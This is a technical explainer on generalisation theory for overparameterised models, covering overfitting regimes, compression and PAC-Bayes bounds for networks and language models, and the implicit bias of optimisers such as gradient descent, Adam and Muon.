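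Exact fits to noisy data do not always turn out this well. Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting, which we can describe by what happens to the excess risk as the number of examples grows:

| Overfitting | Excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Goes to zero | Least squares with a few strong features and very many weak ones |
| Tempered | Settles above zero | Copying the label of the nearest training example |
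| Catastrophic | Has no useful limit | Least squares with as many features as examples |

Suppose 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random. The best possible rule then mispredicts 10% of new labels. With a large training set, the nearest-neighbour rule mispredicts about 18%, because it fails whenever either the copied label or the new one is wrong, but not both.

The overfitting in the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels looks more tempered than benign. The networks fitted all the labels, and their test error rose steadily with the proportion of random labels. However, tempered and benign overfitting are defined by test error as the training set grows without limit, which can't be determined from results for one size of training set.

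### Does simplicity explain it?

Wilson argues that these phenomena need no new theory and are not special to neural networks. In his view, a model class can be as flexible as we like if the learner has a soft preference for some of its models. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that increases with the degree of each term. It fits a straight line to data that lie on a line and uses higher terms only when the data require them, yet it can also fit pure noise. A Gaussian process, an older Bayesian method, reproduces the CIFAR-10 results with partly random labels. Results from Zhang and colleagues also support Wilson's claim that the puzzle is not limited to neural networks. A kernel method, which is linear in a fixed set of features, fitted the MNIST digits exactly and had a test error of 1.2% without regularisation.

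His formal explanation uses the special case of structural risk minimisation in which each model $h$ is its own class, with a weight $P(h)$ chosen in advance. For the 0–1 loss, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If a model with a description of $C$ bits has weight $2^{-C}$, a short description guarantees a small gap. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters to 16.6%.

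Unlike the VC dimension, this bound can differ between true and random labels. If a network fits random labels, running it on the images recovers them. For 50,000 labels in ten classes, describing the network therefore almost always takes about 166,000 bits or more, which puts the bound above 1. A network that fits the true labels may have a far shorter description.

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to using simplicity to explain why these models generalise. The classical theorems relate generalisation to the capacity of a model class, whereas the new accounts appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. They know of no comparable theorem for individual models. Description length also depends on the choice of code, and a code that gives one model a short description can give another a long one. They argue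 that bounds like Wilson's are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen weights, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

Wilson's bound relates a single model's risk to its description length. Once we have found a short description in a code fixed beforehand, the guarantee needs no further assumption that the world is simple. But the theorem would be equally true if we swapped the codes of a straight line and a wildly irregular curve. The proof works because at most $2^C$ models can have descriptions of $C$ bits or fewer, so it is still an argument about small classes. The bound can certify that a particular network generalises, but it does not explain why training found a network that both fits the data and has a short description.

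The bound also cannot explain benign overfitting in the strict sense. Suppose again that 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong, and that a model fits every label. Comparing the model with the true rule reveals which training labels were wrong. Encoding this takes about 0.47 bits per example, so the model's description must grow with the data, and the bound stays above about 0.40 however many examples there are. A sharper version for models without training errors stays above about 0.28, whereas a benign fit has a risk close to 0.10. The bound can therefore show that such a model beats guessing, but not that fitting the noise did little harm.

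Bartlett and colleagues give conditions under which a preference for small norms lets a linear regression fit its training data perfectly and still predict well, but these conditions depend on how the inputs vary. The preference worked well with ten strong features and a million weak ones, but lost nearly all the signal with 10,000 equal features. Norms are also hard to compare across representations. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images with wavelets, the smallest norm that gave an exact fit rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved to 0.6%. This supports Sterkenburg and colleagues' main point that we still need a reason why a given preference suits a given kind of data.

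They consider possible reasons, including that the world is simple and that the way people collect and organise data creates simple patterns. A more modest approach is to look for a match between a learner and one domain. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that deep networks succeed on images because they exploit specific statistical regularities of natural images. Teney and colleagues found that the preference built into standard networks suits image classification but not tabular data. This approach does not provide a general principle, but experiments can test its claims.

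### How far this applies to language models

Large language models are often not overparameterised, as Wilson notes, and pretraining often uses most of the text only once or a few times. They also do not fit their training text exactly, as Izzo's comparison of the Pythia models showed.

During a single pass, the loss on each new batch before the update is an unbiased estimate of the model's current population risk. This holds for networks of any size, as it did for SGD on convex problems. Duplicate documents weaken this argument because the model may have seen the same text before.

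Lavie and colleagues recommend overparameterisation for expensive language models that developers can train only once, because the exact number of parameters then matters less. But their evidence comes from fitting polynomials to a fixed sample, and it may not apply to models trained in one pass through a huge corpus.

Once training repeats the data, the loss on a repeated example no longer estimates the loss on fresh text, so developers need held-out text to measure the gap. Fine-tuning a large model for many passes over a few thousand examples is much closer to the CIFAR-10 experiment. The model may fit every example, including those with errors, and its training loss is then a poor guide to its population risk.

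## Guarantees computed for one trained model

Bounds that cover a whole model class are usually vacuous for large networks, but a developer who has trained one network needs a guarantee only for that network. The simplest comes from testing it on data kept out of training. Others use the training data alone and are useful only if the model has a short description.

### A held-out test set

Suppose a trained classifier mislabels 500 of 10,000 test examples, none of which influenced its training. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to this one model. Setting its right-hand side to 0.05 gives

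$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0136,$$

so with 95% confidence the population risk is within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. The number of parameters plays no part. Hoeffding's inequality also allows for error rates near 50%, where random variation is largest. An exact binomial calculation for an observed rate of 5% narrows the margin to less than half a point. The guarantee covers exactly the network that the developer tested, on the distribution that produced the test examples, which may differ from the one met in use.

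Reusing the test set widens the margin. If a developer trains $k$ models before looking at any test result and then picks the one that scores best on the test set, the union bound replaces $2/\delta$ with $2k/\delta$. The margin grows to 2.0 percentage points for 100 models and 3.0 for a million.

The margin grows much faster if the developer uses test results to decide what to try next. Suppose each test gives only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the new model beat the previous best. The developer can try a different model depending on each answer, so after 1,000 answers the developer might have reached any of up to $2^{1000}$ models. The union bound has to cover them all, which makes the margin 19 points.

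Using a test set to build a model can inflate the model's measured accuracy, so the problem is not just a loose proof. For example, suppose 1,000 models label every input by a coin toss, on a problem with two equally common classes. If we reverse the labels of every model that is right on half or fewer of the 10,000 test examples, then take a majority vote of all 1,000, the vote is right on about 60% of the test examples but only 50% of new ones. A second test set, unused until the end, would reveal the difference.

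### A penalty for code length

Wilson's bound, in which each model $h$ has a weight $P(h)$ chosen in advance, comes from a union bound with unequal shares of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. For a single model, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

$$P\big(R(h) - \hat R_n(h) > \varepsilon_h\big) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon_h^2}.$$

We choose $\varepsilon_h$ so that the right-hand side equals $P(h)\delta$. The weights add up to at most 1, so the failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. Solving for $\varepsilon_h$ gives the penalty in Wilson's bound.

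A code for models supplies the weights. Suppose it describes $h$ in $L(h)$ bits and no description is the beginning of another. A sequence of coin tosses starts with the description of $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$, and it can start with at most one description, so the numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ add up to at most 1. Using them as weights gives

$$R(h) \le \hat R_n(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

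For example, suppose we compress a CIFAR-10 classifier to one kilobyte (8,000 bits) and the compressed version mislabels 2% of the 50,000 training images. At 95% confidence the penalty is 23.6 points, so its population risk is at most 25.6%. The penalty varies with the length of the description as follows:

| Description of the model | Penalty, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 45 bytes | 5.0 |
| 1 kilobyte | 23.6 |
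| 15 kilobytes | 91 |
| 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each | 1,913 |

Guessing among ten equally common classes is wrong 90% of the time, so a 15-kilobyte description is already too long for the guarantee to be better than guessing. The last row is for a network the size of the small Inception model that fitted random labels.

The code used to compress the model must not depend on the training data, but the developer may search for the model in any way. The bound's complexity penalty depends only on the compressed length of the final model. The bound applies to the compressed model, whose predictions can differ from those of the original.

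### The PAC-Bayes form

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this argument from single models to probability distributions over models. The user fixes a distribution $P$, the prior, before seeing the data, and may then choose any distribution $Q$, the posterior. For losses between 0 and 1, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a version due to McAllester and Maurer. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

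$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat R_n(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\ln (Q(h)/P(h))]$ measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one model, this is $\ln(1/P(h))$, as in Wilson's bound.

In the general form, the penalty depends on how precisely the weights must be specified. Suppose one weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the posterior is the same Gaussian, the weight adds nothing to the penalty. Narrowing the posterior to a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero adds 2.6 bits, and narrowing it to 0.01 adds 5.9 bits. A network that tolerates random changes to its weights can therefore have a small penalty even if it has millions of weights.

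### From digits to language models

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) used this idea to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. Langford and Caruana had done the same in 2001 for networks with two hidden units. Dziugaite and Roy started from weights that SGD had found for handwritten digits and adjusted a distribution around them to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. Their guarantee covers a network with weights drawn at random from this distribution, not the network that SGD returned.

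Language models raise two further problems. Tokens in a document depend on one another, and the logarithmic loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi and colleagues (2024) treated each document as one example and mixed the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing to limit the loss. They obtained bounds for models with up to 849 million parameters by restricting training to a small number of adjustable directions, which compressed the models severely. According to the abstract of a follow-up by Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, bounds of this kind covered models that write low-quality text and were vacuous for models with billions of parameters.

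The follow-up counts tokens instead of documents as data points. Given everything that came before a token, the difference between its loss and its expected loss averages zero, so a concentration inequality applies without assuming that tokens are independent. The resulting guarantee bounds the average loss when we keep every context in the training text and redraw only the next token, so it does not directly cover new documents.

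Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, improved the token-level bound and applied it to Pythia checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed amount of computation. For $N$ parameters stored in $b$ bits each, $D$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, the main quantity is the description length per token, approximately

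$$C = \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2.$$

The penalty is $C\ln V + \sqrt{2C}$ plus two smaller terms, one for variation in the loss and one for the harm done by rounding the weights. In the worked example, with three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, $C$ is about 1/9 and the total penalty is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss in natural logarithms). A training loss of 2 nats then gives a bound of 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45.

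Finzi and colleagues computed bounds for checkpoints rounded to four bits per weight, with uniform guessing mixed into their predictions. For $C = 1/9$, the guessing makes up about a tenth of each prediction. The bounds improved with model size, but the two largest parts of the penalty did not shrink, because the number of bits per token was constant. The results omit the 12-billion-parameter model because the rounding failed on it.

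*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a much shorter code that does not list the weights. A "student" model generates candidate training texts using random numbers that a decoder can reproduce. A "teacher", usually a model training on real data, selects one candidate, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the teacher selected. If the teacher's texts are about eight times as probable under the teacher as under the student, recording the selection takes around three bits plus some overhead, however long the text is. The decoder can repeat the student's training from these selections without access to the teacher.

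For models trained with the compute-optimal ratio, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and fewer as the models grow. For models with up to billions of parameters, this gives better bounds than four-bit rounding, even if we assume that rounding does no harm. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass. Further passes lowered the training loss, but the increase in description length outweighed the reduction. These guarantees apply to the student, again with smoothed predictions, not to the teacher or an ordinary model trained directly on the data.

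### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the accuracy of models trained this way on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They trained a teacher from the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, then trained a student to imitate the teacher by adjusting a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The models' answers are random, but the usual proof applies if we treat the random numbers used to generate them as part of each example.

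At 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's performance. The penalty for description length was 7 to 8 points in the three domains with about 440,000 to 500,000 training prompts. By the formula above, a penalty of this size corresponds to a description of roughly one kilobyte. The penalty was smaller for database queries, which had 2.5 million prompts.

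Each bound applies to the compressed student, not the teacher, on new prompts drawn from the same distribution as the student's training prompts. The description omits the base model, which counts as part of the decoder. This is valid if the base model does not depend on the training prompts. But some of those prompts come from public benchmarks such as MMLU, and if Qwen's pretraining text included them, the guarantee would need a further argument.

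A test set would give a tighter guarantee. With 4,096 fresh prompts, Hoeffding's inequality puts the lower limit on accuracy 1.9 points below the measured value, for either the student or the teacher. Zhu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to prompts from a different distribution. Once they have labelled examples that were not used to choose the model, the guarantee no longer includes a penalty for description length.

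### Certifying the original network

Bazinet and colleagues transfer a guarantee from a simpler surrogate model to the original network. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's population risk is therefore at most the surrogate's plus the probability of disagreement, which we can estimate from unlabelled inputs. The table gives their bounds at 99% confidence for a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

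| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the original | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Bound from a surrogate trained on a random subset and tested on the rest | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Bound from a compressed surrogate | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Bound from a PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Norm-based bound on the original | 314 million % | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |

The best bound in both columns uses a test-set guarantee for the surrogate. The guarantee for the compressed CIFAR-10 surrogate is closer to a test-set guarantee than it seems. Bazinet and colleagues trained a network on half the training data without counting its description in the bound, then used the other half to fit an adjustment of about 30 bytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from checking a finished network on data it had not seen.

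The method is useful mainly when labels are scarce. The CIFAR-10 experiment used about 9,000 set-aside images to measure disagreement. If those images were labelled, testing the original network on them would give a bound of about 7.4% at the same error rate.

### Norms and flatness as predictors

A quantity computed from the trained weights might predict which networks generalise well even if the bound based on it is vacuous. Two popular candidates are norms of the weights and how flat the loss is around them.

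The size of a network's weights and the flatness of its loss can both change while its predictions stay the same. Take the model $f(x) = abx$ and one training example with $x = y = 1$. The weights $a = b = 1$ and the weights $a = 0.1$, $b = 10$ define the same function and have zero loss. From the first pair to the second, the sum of squared weights rises from 2 to about 100, and the curvature of the squared loss along $a$ rises from 2 to 200. *Towards a better understanding of generalization measures in deep learning* (Zhang, 2025) found that harmless rescaling or a change of optimiser can give common flatness measures arbitrarily different values.

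The path norm avoids this particular problem. It combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output, so it depends on $ab$ and not on $a$ and $b$ separately. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested it by training a ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images of clothing. The test error fell in a similar way under all three settings below, but the path norm did not:

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm | Change with more data |
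|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 | falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | near 0.1 | no steady trend |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | falls about ten-thousandfold |

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training example. With a learning rate of 0.01, it fell slowly under SGD but rose about a hundredfold under Adam. In another test, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the relation between the path norm and the proportion of corrupted labels.

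One objection is that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, because different optimisers can learn different functions. Zhang and Louis agree, but object to large changes in the measure when the predictions and test error barely move. The experiments with Adam and SGD don't fully answer the objection, because two networks with similar test errors may still compute different functions. A theorem in the same paper answers it for networks whose output is unaffected by the scale of their weights. For these networks, two training runs can compute identical functions at every step while the weights in one run grow as large as we like.

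A measure can be stable across training settings and still fail to track test error. The number of parameters does not change with the optimiser, but it is also the same whether a network is trained on true or random labels. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the distance of the weights from zero was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST, clothing images and CIFAR-10, even though their test errors differ greatly.

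### Certifying and explaining

A test set can certify that a model generalises without explaining why. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) accept a weaker bound in the hope of finding an explanation. They express the internal activity of GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, and derive a bound from the number of features in use. This bound becomes non-vacuous with about 50,000 evaluation samples. They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model would give a tighter bound, but argue that it would offer no insight into the model's structure. But the direct bound would hold whether or not the features were sparse, so the certificate alone cannot show that sparsity causes the model to generalise.

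Compression bounds seem closer to an explanation because the description length can depend on what the model has learned. Zhang and Louis examined the image-classification bounds of Lotfi and colleagues and found that the description-length term hardly changed with the number of training examples on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most of the bound came from the compressed model's training error, which was large and close to its test error. The original networks had almost no training error, so the bound describes how well the compression worked more than how those networks generalise.

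A bound based on functions instead of weights did better in the same experiments. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, estimated with a Gaussian process. The bound ranked the three data sets correctly and fell with the test error as the training set grew. It does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot explain differences between training methods. The Gaussian-process estimate also leaves out the features that a network learns during training.

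Requential codes pass one of these tests, since their length depends on the data. They are short for random strings and simple repetition, longer for images, and longest for text. Larger models also need fewer bits to reach the same loss, which fits the observation that they generalise better. This is evidence about which models are simple in the relevant sense, but it does not explain why training finds them. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, where a training curve can be evidence that a model contains little information but does not explain why the curve has that shape.

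## Which solution each optimiser selects

When many models fit the training data equally well, the optimiser determines which one training returns. For linear models, we can often calculate which one that will be.

### One training example, three solutions

Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 5, and the model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Every pair of weights on the line $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$ has zero squared loss. Three optimisers that start with both weights at zero reach this line at different points.

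- *Gradient descent* follows the gradient, which is always a multiple of (1, 2). The weights move in that direction and stop at (1, 2).
- *Sign descent* uses only the sign of each gradient component, so both weights change by the same amount. If its steps shrink as it approaches the line, it ends at (5/3, 5/3).
- *Greedy coordinate descent* changes only the weight with the largest gradient component. That is always the second, so it ends at (0, 2.5).

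| Optimiser | Final weights | Prediction on (1, 0) | Sum of absolute weights ($\ell_1$) | Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) | Largest weight ($\ell_\infty$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 1 | 3 | **2.24** | 2 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 1.67 | 3.33 | 2.36 | **1.67** |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 0 | **2.5** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Each solution is the smallest exact fit in one of the three norms (in bold), because all three optimisers are forms of *steepest descent*. Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, and the optimisers differ in how they measure size. Among steps of Euclidean length 1, the one along (1, 2) raises the prediction most, by 2.24. If the limit of 1 applies to each weight separately, the best step is (1, 1), which raises the prediction by 3. If it applies to the sum of the changes, the best step is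 (0, 1), which raises the prediction by 2. With one example, the best direction never changes, so each optimiser reaches a prediction of 5 with the smallest possible total movement in its own norm.

Adam behaves like sign descent on this problem. The gradient components are always in the ratio 1 to 2, so Adam's running averages of the gradient are in the same ratio, and so are the square roots of its averages of the squared gradient. Adam divides the first by the second, which cancels the ratio. If we leave out the small constant $\epsilon$, both weights move equally and Adam can only settle at (5/3, 5/3).

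The pattern may not hold with several examples, because the steepest direction can change during training. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, tried steepest descent with the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm on a regression problem with two examples and three weights. The solution depended on the step size, and even with tiny steps it was not the fit with the smallest $\ell_{4/3}$ norm. Coordinate descent can also miss the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

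### Why gradient descent finds the smallest fit

For gradient descent, the result holds for any number of examples. The gradient of the training loss of a linear model is

$$\nabla \hat R_n(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell'(w\cdot x_i,\, y_i)\,x_i,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. This is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs at every step.

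Suppose gradient descent converges to an exact fit $\hat w$, and let $w$ be any other exact fit. Both make the same predictions on the training inputs, so $(w - \hat w)\cdot x_i = 0$ for every $i$. Since $\hat w$ is a weighted sum of the $x_i$, it follows that $(w - \hat w)\cdot \hat w = 0$. The two vectors are perpendicular, and by Pythagoras

$$\|w\|^2 = \|\hat w\|^2 + \|w - \hat w\|^2 > \|\hat w\|^2.$$

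So $\hat w$ is the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. In the example, the sign-descent solution differs from (1, 2) by (2/3, −1/3), which is perpendicular to (1, 2).

The proof requires only that every update is a weighted sum of inputs, so it also covers SGD with any batch size and, as Gunasekar and colleagues point out, the usual forms of momentum. The step size doesn't affect the solution as long as the method converges. The starting point does, because gradient descent finds the exact fit closest to it. If the weights in the example start at (3, 0), they end at (3.4, 0.8), and the prediction on (1, 0) is 3.4 instead of 1.

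### The same functions with different parameters

The bias of gradient descent also depends on how the parameters define the model. Gerbelot and colleagues study a linear model in which each weight is a difference of two squares, $w_j = u_j^2 - v_j^2$. Gradient descent adjusts $u$ and $v$ instead of adjusting $w$ directly, but the model can still represent the same functions. If every $u_j$ and $v_j$ starts at $\alpha$, all the weights start at zero.

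With very small steps, gradient descent on the single example multiplies $u_j$ by $e^{x_js}$ and $v_j$ by $e^{-x_js}$, where $s$ grows until the model fits. The weights are then $w_j = 2\alpha^2\sinh(2x_js)$, and solving for an exact fit gives the following:

| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final weights | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
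| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

When the initial parameters are large, the solution is the one that ordinary gradient descent finds. When they are small, it is close to the coordinate-descent solution, because the parameters must grow many times over, and they grow exponentially, so the one with the larger input becomes much larger than the other. Changing only the scale of the initial parameters can therefore change which function the model learns, even with the same optimiser.

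### Classification and the largest margin

In classification, the logistic loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$ with labels $y = \pm 1$, has no minimiser when the data are *separable*, meaning that some weights classify every training example correctly. Doubling those weights always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. ERM in the strict sense therefore has no solution, and the optimiser's weights grow for as long as training continues. The predicted labels depend only on the direction of the weights.

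Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out this direction. After $t$ steps of gradient descent the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \;\text{ subject to } y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1 \text{ for all } i,$$

where the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows much more slowly than $\ln t$. The direction of $\hat w$ is the one with the largest *margin*,

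$$\min_i \frac{y_i\, w\cdot x_i}{\|w\|},$$

which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. A support vector machine finds the same separator by maximising the margin explicitly. Gradient descent reaches it from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size, although the margin appears nowhere in the loss.

The training examples nearest the boundary determine the direction of the weights because the loss contains an exponential. Once the weights are large, an example with score $y\,w\cdot x$ contributes roughly $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$ times its input to the gradient. An example with a score of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a score of 20, and the imbalance increases as the weights grow. Eventually almost every update is a sum of the nearest examples' inputs, each multiplied by its label and a positive coefficient. The accumulated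 weights take on the same form, which characterises the largest-margin separator.

The direction of the weight vector changes extremely slowly. Suppose two examples have label +1 and inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1/2), and the loss is the exponential loss $e^{-y\,w\cdot x}$, which behaves like the logistic loss for large scores. If gradient descent starts from zero and minimises the sum of the two losses with tiny steps, the weights at time $t$ are $w_1 = \ln(1+t)$ and $w_2 = 2\ln(1+t/4)$. The largest-margin direction is (1, 2), so $w_2/w_1$ should approach 2.

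| Time $t$ | Total training loss | $w_2/w_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 1.60 |
| 1 million | 0.000005 | 1.80 |
| 1 trillion | 0.000000000005 | 1.90 |

In general, the training loss falls as $1/t$ and the error in the direction falls as $1/\ln t$, so halving the directional error requires squaring the number of steps.

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, found that scaling up the steps to compensate for the vanishing gradient brings the margin towards its maximum much faster, with a gap of order $\ln t/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps. They also found that gradient descent reaches the largest margin if the loss falls faster than any power of the score, but may not if the loss falls like a fixed power. In the second case, an example with twice another's score always has a fixed fraction of the other's influence, however large the weights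 become, so distant examples continue to affect the solution.

Growing weights can also raise the loss on new data while the error falls. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger weights make the model more confident, so each remaining mistake has a higher loss. Stopping when the validation loss began to rise would have produced a less accurate classifier, but with less overconfident probabilities.

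### Margins for Adam and Muon

For separable data and the exponential loss, Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent in any norm approaches the largest margin in that norm, provided that the steps are not too large. This result is simpler than the one for regression because the weights grow without limit and the early steps stop mattering. The margin formula is the same, but with the chosen norm of the weights in the denominator. For example, the $\ell_\infty$ margin divides by the largest absolute weight. It equals an example's distance from the boundary, measured by adding up the absolute changes in its coordinates.

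Suppose the only training example is (1, 2), with label +1. Gradient descent ends with weights in the direction (1, 2), sign descent in (1, 1) and coordinate descent in (0, 1). On the new input (3, −2), sign descent predicts +1 and the other two predict −1.

Adam approximates sign descent when its steps become small, because the gradient then changes little over the period that its running averages cover. The average gradient is close to the current gradient, and the root of the average squared gradient is close to the current gradient's absolute value, so their ratio is close to the gradient's sign. Chenyang Zhang, Difan Zou and Yuan Cao proved in 2024 that Adam without $\epsilon$ finds the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin for linear classifiers. With $\epsilon$ included, it eventually dominates the denominator as the gradient shrinks, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. A 2021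 analysis that included $\epsilon$ but not momentum accordingly found a bias towards the largest Euclidean margin. The 2024 result is usually more relevant, because training usually ends before $\epsilon$ matters.

AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, adds up all past squared gradients instead of averaging recent ones. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that on separable data these sums stay bounded, so early steps keep their influence and the final direction of the weight vector can depend on the starting point and the step size.

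Muon, if it orthogonalises its updates exactly, performs steepest descent in the *spectral norm*, which is a matrix's largest singular value, or the most it can stretch a unit vector. When this norm is limited, the best step has a singular value equal to the limit in every singular direction where the gradient is nonzero. Gradient descent is steepest descent in the *Frobenius norm*, the Euclidean length of all the matrix's entries. Suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix is trained on a single example with label +1 and a diagonal input matrix with entries 2 and 1, so the score is $2W_{11} + W_{22}$. The diagonal weights end up in the ratio 2 to 1 under gradient descent and 1 to 1 under exact Muon. Chen Fan, Mark Schmidt and Christos Thrampoulidis proved the spectral result for linear classifiers with several classes in 2025.

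### From linear models to networks

Gronich and Vardi extended these results to some neural networks in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (February 2026). A network is *homogeneous* if multiplying all its parameters by any $c > 0$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A two-layer network without bias terms whose hidden units output $\max(0, z)$ is homogeneous with $L = 2$. The margin of a set of parameters is now the smallest score on the training data after we rescale the parameters to have norm 1.

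Gronich and Vardi found that Adam is biased towards solutions with a large margin relative to the largest absolute parameter, and Muon towards solutions with a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the other parameters, as is usual, the norm also depends on the two learning rates. If Muon's learning rate is ten times Adam's, each matrix's spectral norm is divided by ten in the combined norm, so the matrices can be ten times as large for the same norm as they could with equal learning rates.

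The conclusion for networks is weaker than for linear models. The parameters approach the direction of a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin (a KKT point), but this point may not be even a local optimum of the margin. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) compares this result with proving that an optimiser reaches a point with zero gradient, which need not be a minimum.

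Gronich and Vardi also assume a great deal about the network and the training:

- The network must be smooth, which excludes the common activation $\max(0, z)$ but allows its square.
- It must be homogeneous, which generally excludes the skip connections used in most large models.
- The direction of the parameters must converge, and to a separator with a positive margin. Others have proved convergence for gradient descent, but no one has for Adam or Muon.
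- The learning rate must shrink, though slowly enough that the total distance the optimiser could travel remains unlimited. For $L = 2$ it must fall faster than $1/\sqrt t$.
- The analysis treats training as continuous, uses all the data at every step, leaves out Adam's $\epsilon$, and has Muon orthogonalise exactly.

Two-layer networks were trained to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 MNIST images until the loss reached $10^{-8}$. Normalised gradient descent produced the largest Euclidean margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest $\ell_\infty$ margins. The ranking was the same with the non-smooth activation that the theorems don't cover. These experiments support the predictions about margins, but they don't show which margin leads to better accuracy on new images.

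### Muon as people run it

In practice, Muon orthogonalises only approximately. It divides the momentum matrix by its Frobenius norm plus a stabiliser of $10^{-7}$, then runs its five Newton–Schulz rounds, each of which applies this polynomial to the singular values:

$$p(s) = 3.4445s - 4.7750s^3 + 2.0315s^5.$$

Wu, Mansouri and Zhu proved in *From Spectral to Frobenius* (October 2026) that these approximations can eliminate the spectral bias. For linear classifiers on separable data, Muon with a fixed number of rounds and a positive stabiliser ends at the classifier with the largest Frobenius margin, as gradient descent does.

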